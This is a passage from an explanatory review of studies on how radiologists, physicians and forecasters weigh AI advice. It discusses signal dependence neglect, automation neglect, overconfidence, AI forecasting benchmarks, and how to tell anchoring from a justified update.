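Signal dependence neglect removes the guarantee, because a radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can misjudge both how strong the AI's evidence is and which way it points. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition and that a shadow on the X-ray raises the radiologist's estimate to 40%. For images with such a shadow, the AI usually predicts about 60% if the patient has the condition and 30% if not. A prediction of 30% is therefore evidence against the condition.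 But it is also twice the base rate, so a radiologist who ignores that the AI's prediction already reflects the shadow will treat it as evidence for the condition and raise the estimate further.

Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, while a perfect reasoner with the same information would have lowered them.

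The researchers also grouped the readings by how someone who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's would respond to the AI's prediction. They then measured how the gap between the readings and the specialists' verdict changed with AI.

| Expected response when ignoring overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in gap | Change for a perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
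| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

The gains and losses almost cancel, which fits the finding that the average barely changed. The formula predicts the direction of these changes better than their size. For readings where the AI should have helped, the formula predicts an improvement of 1.8 points, a fifth of what the researchers observed.

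Chance may also exaggerate the pattern in the table, because the researchers used the same unaided estimates to sort the readings and to measure the change. A radiologist who happens to misread an X-ray will tend to do better the next time, whatever the AI predicts. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, show this problem in 140 radiologists from the same experiment. Weaker radiologists seemed to benefit much more from AI when they measured unaided skill and benefit on the same patients, but they could no longer detect a relationship between skill and benefit when they used different patients for each. This problem does not affect the finding that uncertain predictions did harm, because that analysis sorts readings by the AI's prediction alone.

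Radiologists lowered their estimates, and improved, when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. Fear of liability for a missed disease is a simpler explanation of how radiologists use AI, but it cannot explain this result, because it implies that they raise their estimates when the AI's is higher and ignore it when it is lower. It would explain why AI predictions between 20% and 60% pushed estimates up.

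### How much depends on the specialists' verdict

All of these results depend on the specialists' verdict being correct. If the AI detected signs of disease that people overlook, the specialists would have counted those correct predictions as errors, and the radiologists should have given the AI even more weight than the researchers calculated.

Agarwal and colleagues tried several other standards. When they replaced the specialists' verdict with the average unaided estimate of the other participants, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. This standard probably favours the radiologists, who may share blind spots, but the result shows that the AI's lead over most of them depends on which standard is used.

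The average effect of the AI's predictions also depended on the standard. The predictions increased the radiologists' average gap by 0.8 or 1.9 points when the standard came from the other participants, and reduced it by 0.6 points when the standard was the specialists' average probability. These effects are all small, and uncertain predictions made the radiologists' judgments worse under every standard. The claim that AI advice can make some judgments worse is therefore better supported than the claim that it has no effect on average.

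The evidence for automation neglect is more fragile. The radiologists' average probability was 23%, but the specialists found the conditions in only about 15% of cases. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis after converting each unaided estimate into the frequency of disease it implied. The weight on the AI's evidence rose from 0.26 to 0.60, and the weight on the radiologist's own evidence fell from 0.88 to 0.64. In the example above, these weights would give 49% instead of 30%. An answer of 49% is almost exactly right if the AI's evidence is independent, but it is a much larger overreaction than 30% if the AI adds no new information.

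After this correction, the version of the formula that ignores overlap still fitted best of the three, though all three fitted worse than before. The experiment therefore supports signal dependence neglect more firmly than it supports the claim that radiologists give the AI much less weight than their own judgment.

The setting was reasonably realistic, since the participants disagreed with the specialists about as often as the radiologists who originally read these X-rays did. Participants who could earn a bonus for accuracy appeared to move further toward the AI's estimates than the others did, but their own estimates were no more accurate.

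The AI's age is a bigger limitation. A more accurate system might give fewer of the uncertain predictions that did harm, and Yu and colleagues found that radiologists performed worse when the AI's errors were larger. But underweighting a more accurate AI also wastes more information. A system that read the clinical history as well as the X-ray would share more evidence with the radiologist, who could then count more of it twice. The net effect is unclear, so the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, and their conclusion that hospitals should assign most cases to either the AI or an unaided radiologist, may not apply to newer systems.

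### Physicians who moved less for an AI than for a dipstick

Researchers cannot say exactly how much a radiologist should learn from CheXpert, because they don't know exactly what the radiologist saw in the image. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) avoided this problem by specifying how accurate the advice was. They surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians, from more than a fifth of the country's clinics, about fictional patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each of six patients, the physicians estimated the probability of an infection, received a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. They also said whether they would prescribe antibiotics.

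The researchers randomly split the physicians into two groups. One group received results from a dipstick, a common urine test. The other received results from an imaginary AI that analysed the patient's records and the dipstick. The researchers told both groups that their results would be positive for 80% of patients with an infection and negative for 60% of patients without one.

A positive result is therefore twice as likely for an infected patient as for an uninfected one (80% versus 40%). A negative result is three times as likely for an uninfected patient (60% versus 20%), so it is stronger evidence. A physician who starts at 50% should move to 67% after a positive result and to 25% after a negative one.

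The physicians changed their probabilities by an average of 18.5 points after a dipstick result, and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. Much of the difference came from physicians who barely responded to the AI. About a third of the AI group changed their estimates by less than three points for most patients, compared with 7% of the dipstick group.

Huang and colleagues used a formula similar to Grether's to estimate how much weight the physicians gave each result, where 1 is correct.

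| | Dipstick | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a positive result | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| Weight on a negative result | 1.12 | 0.55 |

With these weights, a physician who starts at 50% would move to 65% after a positive AI result, close to the correct 67%. After a negative result, the physician would move only to 35%, instead of the correct 25%. The physicians moved about equally far in log-odds in both directions, as if positive and negative AI results were equally informative. Even those who responded to the AI made this mistake. Danish doctors learn in training that this dipstick is better at ruling out an infection than confirming one, and the researchers suggest that the doctors had no such rule for the AI.

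This error affected treatment. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

The comparison with the dipstick is imperfect because the AI used some information the physicians already had. They had read about each patient's other illnesses and current prescriptions, and the AI used past diagnoses and prescriptions. A physician who noticed this overlap should have adjusted their estimate less in response to the AI than to the dipstick. Some of the 41% could therefore reflect good reasoning, though the overlap alone would not explain why the physicians responded especially weakly to negative results.

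Distrust of the AI may also have been reasonable. The researchers asked the physicians to assume that the tool had clinical approval, but a physician may doubt that a new product will work as well as its developers promise. In written comments, physicians who ignored the AI were often sceptical of it or complained that they could not see how it worked. None mentioned legal liability, perhaps because malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark. The physicians who ignored the AI worked in clinics that used less technology, but their prescribing was no worse than their colleagues'.

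### Reacting to the same test twice

Huang and colleagues then tested signal dependence neglect directly. Each physician judged three more patients and saw both an AI result and a dipstick result, which always agreed. The researchers told half the physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and repeated this beside every result. They told the other half that the AI had not used it, so the two results were separate evidence.

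The researchers calculated that physicians should have changed their probability estimates by an average of 7.3 points less when the AI had already used the dipstick result. In fact, the two groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount, and the data rule out a difference of more than about three points.

This result shows that the physicians did not adjust for overlap. On its own, it could mean that they changed their estimates too much when the results overlapped or too little when the results were independent. The weights suggest that they did both. When the AI had already used the dipstick, the physicians gave a pair of positive results a weight of 1.28, which is too much, and a pair of negative results a weight of 0.91. When the results were independent, the weights were only 0.76 for positive pairs and 0.57 for negative pairs.

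The clearest evidence of double counting comes from prescriptions. The researchers compared physicians' decisions after a positive AI result alone with their decisions after the same result plus a positive dipstick test that the AI had already used. Physicians prescribed antibiotics nearly twice as often when they saw both, although the symptoms were the same and the dipstick added almost no information.

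More than three quarters of the physicians said it was important to see the dipstick separately. That would make sense if they could interpret it better than the AI, but fewer than 30% believed they could, and excluding those physicians did not change the results.

The Danish experiment supports the radiology experiment's finding about overlap, and the explanation is easier to identify because the physicians knew exactly which evidence the AI shared with them. However, the patients were fictional, so the researchers had no real outcomes with which to measure whether the AI made the physicians' probabilities better calibrated. The physicians also used the AI only once, so they could not learn how often it was right. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues in which radiologists who received feedback over time rejected an AI's information less often, though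 they did not stop rejecting it. Automation neglect may therefore fade somewhat with experience, but it is unknown whether double counting would too.

### Overconfidence as a reason for ignoring good advice

People may also neglect good advice because they overestimate their own judgment. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tested this explanation in three experiments with 337 people, mostly students. The participants played lawyers predicting whether potential jurors thought that terminally ill people should be allowed to end their lives. They saw five facts about each potential juror, such as age and how often they attended religious services, then chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was correct.

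Most participants could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction and the probability that it was right. The researchers told them that the equation had been correct 77% of the time for the people used to build it. For new people, it was correct 74% of the time.

In the first experiment, participants clicked the button for fewer than half of the jurors. Those who had access to the equation were right about 65% of the time but were about 76% confident on average. Afterwards, they estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those who had received no feedback on their earlier answers estimated 61% on average, and those who had received feedback estimated 49%. Both groups had actually been right in about 25% of those cases.

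This shows that the participants were overconfident and that they neglected the equation, but not that one caused the other. To test for a causal link, Sieck and Arkes had to make people less overconfident and see whether they then used the equation more. Telling participants the right answer after each judgment did not reduce their overconfidence, and neither did showing them a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

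In the third experiment, the researchers made the chart harder to ignore by having participants recall their average confidence and accuracy, then state how far they should adjust their confidence. When the equation became available, these participants looked at it for 68% of the jurors, compared with 48% for those who had not done the exercise. They were also right 68% of the time instead of 64%, and their overconfidence fell from 10 points to 6.

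Average confidence was the same in both groups, so the smaller gap came from better answers. This fits the explanation that the exercise lowered people's confidence in their own intuition, which led them to consult the equation and then gain some confidence from it. In a separate test without the equation, the exercise lowered confidence from 75% to 71%. But in the second experiment, asking people to track how they did when they disagreed with the equation made them consult it more without making them less overconfident. Familiarity with the equation may therefore have been enough to increase its use.

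These participants were not experts, and they could avoid seeing the advice, whereas the radiologists had the AI's predictions on the screen. Overconfidence might explain why people don't look at advice, but not how much weight they give it once they have seen it. Professionals also neglect optional advice, though. Sieck and Arkes describe an equation for diagnosing heart disease that emergency physicians used for only 2.8% of patients once its use became voluntary. They also cite a 1996 study by Whitecotton in which financial analysts who were more confident in their own forecasts relied less on a statistical aid.

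How much radiologists gain from AI may depend more on knowing the limits of their own judgment than on experience. Yu and colleagues found that years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin that found that radiologists gained more from AI when their beliefs about their own accuracy were better calibrated.

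## The view that AI advice makes probability judgments better

Agarwal and colleagues had to judge their radiologists against a panel of specialists, who may also have been wrong. Forecasting avoids this problem because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, such as an election result or an exchange rate. Researchers have also made the most favourable case for AI advice in this field. They argue that an AI can supply facts and base rates that people lack, and that discussing a question with it makes people think harder. They can accept that people shift their forecasts toward the AI's number, because if someone's own forecast is poor enough, moving toward even a mediocre number improves it.

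### An overconfident assistant that still helped

In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) tested two AI assistants, one designed to give good forecasting advice and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. A control group had an older, much weaker model, which the researchers had instructed not to make forecasts.

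The 991 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In November 2023 they forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the number of commercial flights on the last day of the year and the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. Everyone had to send their assistant at least one message but could ignore its replies.

Schoenegger and colleagues measured the distance between each forecast and the true figure, and scaled it so that they could average across questions. The average error was 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one than in the control group. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance.

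This is surprising because the overconfident assistant was a much worse forecaster. When the researchers asked each assistant for its own forecasts, the good one was off by 4% to 55%, and the overconfident one by 13% to 471%.

Part of the puzzle is explained by a question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power that runs to very large numbers. Many participants guessed far too low, and some seem to have given Bitcoin's price in dollars instead. The median forecast was about 100,000 times higher among people with the overconfident assistant, which happened to bring them closer to the correct answer. Without this question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a detectable difference. The researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the data, so this result is less secure than the main one. The overconfident assistant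 reduced error both with and without the question.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself made people deliberate. Participants may also have had little idea how large some of these quantities were. Someone who doesn't know whether the world has ten thousand or a million flights a day will benefit even from a figure that is 46% too high, which is what the overconfident assistant gave when asked directly. Its users had less than a tenth of the control group's error on that question. On the rouble, whose current value is easy to look up, the assistant's forecast was 70% too high, and its users did slightly worse than the control group. Anchoring on the assistant's forecasts would produce both results.

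The control group used a model that was weaker than the other two and gave no forecasts, so either difference could explain the benefit. No participants worked without AI, and the researchers acknowledge that their assistants could in principle have been worse than no assistant, though they think this unlikely.

The participants were also far from expert. The researchers split them into a more skilled and a less skilled half, based partly on three short probability questions, and found that both halves benefited equally. But the supposedly more skilled half was not detectably better at the main questions, so this result is weak evidence about people with real forecasting skill. Laypeople can forecast much worse than experts. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, 223 university participants forecast the results of a study that researchers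 had also forecast. Before they got any help, the participants' median squared error was 0.28, compared with 0.09 for the researchers.

### What forecasters did with statistical models

Years before these assistants existed, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence community, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether statistical models could improve people's forecasts. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe a 2019 trial in which 1,085 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave probabilities for 398 questions over eight months. A typical question asked what petrol would cost in Nairobi that November.

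About half of the participants, the control group, used a separate website with no charts or models. The researchers randomly assigned the other 547 to see charts of historical data, the charts plus a model's forecast, or the charts plus a model they could adjust. The basic model, ARIMA, projects the past pattern of a series into the future. It was available for 177 questions and was about as accurate as the human forecasts.

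Seeing the model's forecasts barely helped the average participant. Benjamin and colleagues report that it helped skilled forecasters, because the best quarter of scores was better in the group that saw the model than in the control group. However, they identified skilled forecasters by their scores in the same trial. Scores also varied more in the model group, so the model may have helped some people and hurt others regardless of skill. Participants rarely used the tools for adjusting the model.

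The project's main result was that the hybrid system's best combined forecast had a Brier score about 10% lower (better) than the control group's best. But the hybrid system's forecast drew on people from both groups and used a better formula for combining their forecasts. In the researchers' reconstruction, the formula accounts for about a third of the advantage, and adding the hybrid group's forecasters accounts for nearly all the rest. On questions where the strongest model was available, combined forecasts from people who had seen model forecasts had a 6% lower Brier score than those from people who had not, but this difference could be due to chance.

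*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence about skill, from an earlier trial in the same programme. The researchers measured skill on 126 separate questions for which no model was available. Participants had not recorded a forecast before seeing the model's forecast, so the researchers inferred their starting beliefs from a group that never saw it. On average, people gave the model a weight of 0.14 and their own belief 0.86. The more skilled half gave the model about twice as much weight as the other half did, and were better at recognising the questions on which it would beat most people.

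The forecasters may have been sensible to give the models a weight of 0.14, although this resembles the automation neglect that economists found in radiologists. In the researchers' simulations, giving the models more weight improved forecasts where the models were good and worsened them at least as much where the models were bad. The forecasters needed to know where the models were good more than they needed to trust the models.

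### Whether shared advice makes forecasts too alike

Averaging many people's forecasts works well because their errors partly cancel. If everyone consults the same AI, they may all err in the same direction, so advice that improves each person's forecast could still make the averaged forecast less accurate.

Abeliuk and colleagues found that forecasts varied less among people who saw the model (variance 0.052) than among those who did not (0.073). A drop of about this size is expected if everyone moves 14% of the way toward the same number. The gaps between forecasts then shrink to 86% of their original size, and the variance, which depends on squared gaps, shrinks to 74%. The average also moves toward that number, so the crowd's average may still become more accurate if the number is good.

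Schoenegger and colleagues looked for damage by measuring the error of each group's median forecast, which stands in for the judgment of the crowd.

| | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident assistant | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The good assistant did not make the crowd's forecasts less accurate in either analysis. The overconfident assistant either improved them or nearly doubled their error, depending on whether the analysis included one particular question. The researchers conclude only that AI assistance does not consistently make group forecasts worse.

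Consulting different AIs might not restore much variety. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models from different companies for probabilities on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on people typically found 0.1 to 0.3. But 0.77 probably exaggerates the similarity, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two unrelated forecasters who always answered close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors.

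Spiro also checked whether forecasts on Metaculus moved toward the models' answers after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. On 179 questions that were open before and after, Spiro detected no shift after accounting for the general movement of forecasts toward the truth. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and the second measurement came as early as February 2023, when few forecasters were likely to be using AI routinely.

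### Teams that worked with language models

Ming (2026) argues in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* that the benefit of AI depends mainly on the person. In the study, 78 students and other adults in Berkeley, California, worked in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and the other fourteen each had one of four language models. Each team discussed ten questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on events, and each member then entered their own probability.

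Ming afterwards sorted the people who had AI into three groups according to how they had used it.

| | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone (average) | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 0.035 |

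The nine people who reasoned back and forth did better than any of the models and almost as well as the market. They also scored much higher than the other AI users on questionnaires about intellectual humility, curiosity and perspective-taking. Among all 42 people with AI, those who scored higher on perspective-taking made more accurate forecasts, with a modest correlation of 0.32. Intelligence test scores predicted accuracy only among people without AI.

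These results only weakly support the claim in the title. Ming reports how accurate each model was alone, but not whether teams with better models made better forecasts. Fourteen teams and four models are also too few for such a comparison to detect much. Ming supports the claim that "model benchmarks" don't matter with a different finding, that human intelligence scores didn't matter.

The two groups with the most striking results had nine people each, and Ming did not assign anyone to a way of working, so people who would have forecast well anyway may have used the AI differently. Teammates discussed the same questions, so their forecasts were not independent, although the analysis treats individuals separately. Ming calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

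The 42 people with AI had an average Brier score of about 0.136. That is only slightly better than the average for people without AI, and more than twice the average for the models alone. Most of the people with AI would have scored better by submitting the model's number unchanged.

### Researchers who traded alongside AI

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, tested people closer to being experts. They recruited 97 researchers, including doctoral students and university faculty, to bet on whether published findings from their own fields would hold up when another team repeated the study. The study used 30 findings, five from each of six fields. Participants bought and sold contracts that paid out if the finding replicated, so the final price served as the group's probability.

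In the mixed markets, the researchers traded against software agents, which were not language models, trained on the results of 402 earlier replications. The markets took place in April 2023. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the final price and the outcome.

| Field | AI traders only | Researchers and AI | Researchers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 45 | 41 | 41 |
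| Sociology | 47 | 42 | 54 |
| Psychology | 53 | 52 | 38 |
| Marketing | 43 | 49 | – |
| Political science | 48 | 39 | – |
| Education | 46 | 49 | – |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets generally match or beat markets with AI traders alone, but the differences are small and there were only five findings per field. A price of 50% in every market would have produced an average gap of 50 points, so none of the three arrangements was very useful. Across all 30 findings, the Brier score calculated from the final prices was 0.246 for the mixed markets and 0.249 for the AI traders alone, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. In the 15 markets that the researchers also ran without AI, people alone scored 0.244 and the mixed markets 0.258.

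The AI traders could contribute little because they barely distinguished one finding from another. When they traded on their own, they set a price between 61% and 76% in every market.

### A baseline that has moved

When Schoenegger and colleagues ran their experiment, GPT-4 had recently done worse than the median human forecast in a real tournament, so a person working with such a model could reasonably hope to beat it. AI forecasters have since improved so much that new evidence is needed to justify this hope.

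The usual standard for human skill is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and similar websites. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) reported in *AIA Forecaster* that a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater had equalled the superforecasters on this test. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems on its leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above them on the market questions.

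Calling the AI systems' accuracy "indistinguishable" from the superforecasters' is a weaker claim than calling it equal. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%, so those results are also consistent with the superforecasters being modestly more accurate.

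In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected to the comparison between superforecasters and AI systems. The superforecasters last answered questions for the benchmark in 2024, and the AI systems have faced different questions since, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, which they normally discuss and revise. Many of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, test access to data more than judgment. In the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one survey respondent adds that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually win by luck.

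The institute had listed the ageing baseline among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until then, Metaculus offers a partial answer, because its professional forecasters compete against AI systems on the same questions every season. Good Judgment cited those contests as evidence that people still lead by a large margin, as they did in 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead over a team of the ten best AI systems fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The last two gaps are very small, and the summer one is well within the range of chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system individually.

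Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reaches a similar conclusion, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) retracts an argument from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, though de Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company.

Good Judgment's objection about copying matters most for AI advice. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown. An AI that repeats the market price can score well, but it gives no new information to a forecaster who has already seen that price. At least one system does more than copy the price. Alur and colleagues tested their AI on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market. It was slightly less accurate than the market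 price, but combining the two beat the price alone, an improvement that copying could not have produced.

### What a forecaster's edits can add

Suppose an AI gives an event a 70% chance when the best possible estimate is 60%. A forecaster can improve on the AI by choosing any number between 50% and 70%. If the best estimate is 67%, the number has to be between 64% and 70%. As AI systems become more accurate, the range of changes that help gets narrower. A forecaster who makes a large change on a hunch will then make the forecast worse, even if the change is in the right direction.

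Ming's participants mostly failed this test. People did little better in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which covers tasks other than forecasting. AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people on these tasks, and the best method of adding human judgment raised accuracy by 0.4 points. People followed the AI more than they corrected it. When they saw its top two answers on questions where its confidence was low, they became much more accurate on the questions it had got right, but not detectably more accurate on those it had got wrong.

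There is better evidence that people have information the AI lacks. In Alur and colleagues' test, the market price, which reflects the judgment of many traders, was more accurate than the AI's forecast. Combining the two was more accurate still, so each improved the other. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that a weaker forecaster who makes different errors can add more than a stronger one who repeats what is already known.

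But a formula combined those forecasts, and nobody edited the AI's number. A person who starts from that number loses some of the independence that made the traders' judgment useful. The result therefore supports collecting people's forecasts separately more than it supports letting people adjust the AI's answer. Oversight arrangements can specify the rules for combining the forecasts.

Good Judgment offers an example of what experienced people might add to an AI's forecast. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, Good Judgment's superforecasters were 100% sure of an interest rate cut. The market's probability was in the low 90s, and that of an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* dipped below 90% before catching up with the market. The Fed did cut rates, but raising a correct forecast from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by less than 0.01, and one success cannot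 show whether such certainty is justified. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which is stronger evidence, but they were not editing an AI's forecast.

### Accuracy without calibration

No published study appears to have scored experienced forecasters' calibration with and without AI. The August 2026 survey of AI forecasting cites only the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues and Ming's pilot when it discusses AI assistance for human forecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues collected estimates of quantities, not probabilities. Benjamin and colleagues and Ming collected probabilities but reported only overall Brier scores for individuals. Hegeman and colleagues measured calibration separately, but in novices learning to classify cells.

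In Ming's data, the nine people who used AI to check their own guesses had an average Brier score of 0.317. Uncertainty contributes at most 0.25 to that score, so their calibration error must have exceeded their resolution by at least 0.067. Chance inflates calibration error when each person answers only ten questions, but a score this poor suggests that many of them were confident and wrong. Ming did not record what they would have said without the AI, so we don't know whether it caused this.

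AI advice could also correct overconfidence. Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to hedge unless developers statistically correct their output. A model might give 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. Moving toward the model's estimate would improve the calibration of a forecaster whose probabilities are too extreme, but it would make a forecaster who was already well calibrated too cautious.

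## Telling an anchoring error from a justified change of mind

A radiologist who raises a probability estimate from 20% to 40% after seeing an AI's 60% may have been swayed by the number itself or may have learned something from it. The shift is the same in both cases, yet researchers sometimes count it as anchoring bias. Rosbach and colleagues, for instance, calculated that their pathologists moved on average 51% of the way toward the AI's estimate and called this a moderate degree of anchoring, although moving about halfway toward an independent adviser is generally reasonable.

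### The objection that experiments mislabel trust as bias

In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Jason Collins (2025) argues that some researchers design experiments that create the behaviour they then call a bias. His main example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from a simple statistical model. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice questions consistent with that figure. They then secretly reversed eight of the model's answers to the 36 test questions, lowering its accuracy to 58%, and treated agreement with the reversed answers as a sign of anchoring.

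Collins points out that the workers had good reason to agree. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time alone. If the model really is right 85% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the worker's, it will be right in 79% of their disagreements, so the worker should usually accept its answer. At the model's true accuracy of 58%, it would be right in only 48% of disagreements. The workers could not have known this because the researchers had misled them about the model's accuracy.

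In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues tried several ways to reduce anchoring, such as giving workers more time when the model was unsure. Collins notes that whenever workers followed fewer of the model's wrong answers, they also followed fewer of its right ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. They had become more sceptical of the model but no better at telling when it was right.

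Collins thinks people more often give a good model too little weight than too much. In data from a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could change ten of a model's forecasts made them less accurate on average. Collins also cites a review of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This is weaker support because people could also do worse by following the AI when they shouldn't.

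### The reply that experts are there to notice errors

Hospitals have more reason to care whether their radiologists catch the AI's mistakes than whether the workers reasoned badly. Real systems also make mistakes, and an untreated cancer harms the patient even if the radiologist had good reason to trust the AI. Experts can also check the advice against their own reading of each case, and the experiments that planted errors in mammography ratings tested whether they do.

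A correct accuracy figure can also mislead people. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists an AI that was 94% accurate at judging whether each of 33 possible findings was present in a dog's X-ray. But only 7% of the possible findings were present, and the AI was right just 52% of the time when it flagged one, though it was wrong only about 1% of the time when it didn't. A radiologist who knew only the 94% figure would trust the flags far too much.

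Experts who notice errors should move less toward bad advice than toward good advice. The pathologists did, though they still moved somewhat toward the bad advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) is less encouraging. When an AI wrongly advised against good treatment plans, participants chose those plans in 4.1% of decisions, down from 15.5%. The size of the shift did not differ detectably between good and poor advice, but with only three cases of each, a real difference would have been easy to miss.

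The dispute affects what a hospital should do. If radiologists follow wrong advice because they overestimate the AI's accuracy, telling them its true error rate should help. If seeing the AI's estimate shifts their judgment toward it, however accurate they think the AI is, that information won't be enough.

### How the best policy depends on the error rate

Suppose a radiologist is 80% sure of every answer and is right 80% of the time. The radiologist puts a patient's probability of disease at 20%, and then an AI answers "disease". Assume that half of all patients have the disease, that the AI errs equally often on patients with and without it, and that its errors are unrelated to the radiologist's.

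If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, it is 19 times as likely to answer "disease" for a sick patient as for a healthy one (95% versus 5%). The radiologist's odds of 1 to 4 become 19 to 4, or 83%. If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, that answer is only 2.3 times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one, and the correct probability is 37%.

| | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 30% of cases |
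|---|---|---|
| Correct probability after starting at 20% | 83% | 37% |
| Accuracy if the radiologist always adopts the AI's answer | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the radiologist always keeps their own answer | 80% | 80% |

A radiologist who raises a probability estimate from 20% to 60% has moved too little if the advice came from the first AI and too far if it came from the second. When the radiologist disagrees with the AI, the best policy is to adopt the first AI's answer but ignore the second's.

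Real radiologists are surer of some answers than others. Under the same assumptions, they should overrule the AI only when their confidence in their own answer exceeds the AI's accuracy, which is 95% for the first AI and 70% for the second. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore follow many of the first AI's rare mistakes, as Collins's argument implies. But a radiologist who treats the second AI like the first will be right 70% of the time, which is worse than having no AI. In the two main mammography experiments with planted errors, about 30% of the ratings were wrong, so they show how radiologists cope with an AI like the second.

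### Numbers that carry no information

Researchers can tell an anchoring error from a justified change of mind by using a number that carries no information, because any movement toward it is then an error. Tversky and Kahneman did this in 1974 with a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People who saw 10 estimated that 25% of African countries belonged to the United Nations, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%.

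Branch and colleagues came close to this test when they showed random percentages to 27 radiologists, some still in training. The radiologists' estimates before seeing the mammogram correlated with the random number at 0.68, and their final estimates still depended on these first ones. In the second of the two rounds, a first estimate ten points higher went with a final estimate about five points higher, whether or not the image showed cancer.

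Collins's objection applies here too, because the researchers had described the number as another radiologist's estimate, which would normally deserve some weight. Without the number, the radiologists gave the higher probability to the mammogram with cancer 71% of the time. With it, they did no better than chance, at 46% in the first round and 48% in the second. A perfect reasoner who believed the researchers would also have done worse with the number, because it added noise to real evidence. If that reasoner did equally well from the images and took each number for a well-calibrated estimate based on separate evidence, the drop would have been to roughly 59%. The radiologists' larger drop suggests that they also gave the images too little weight. But they gave only 234 final estimates with the number, so misplaced trust could account for much of the effect.

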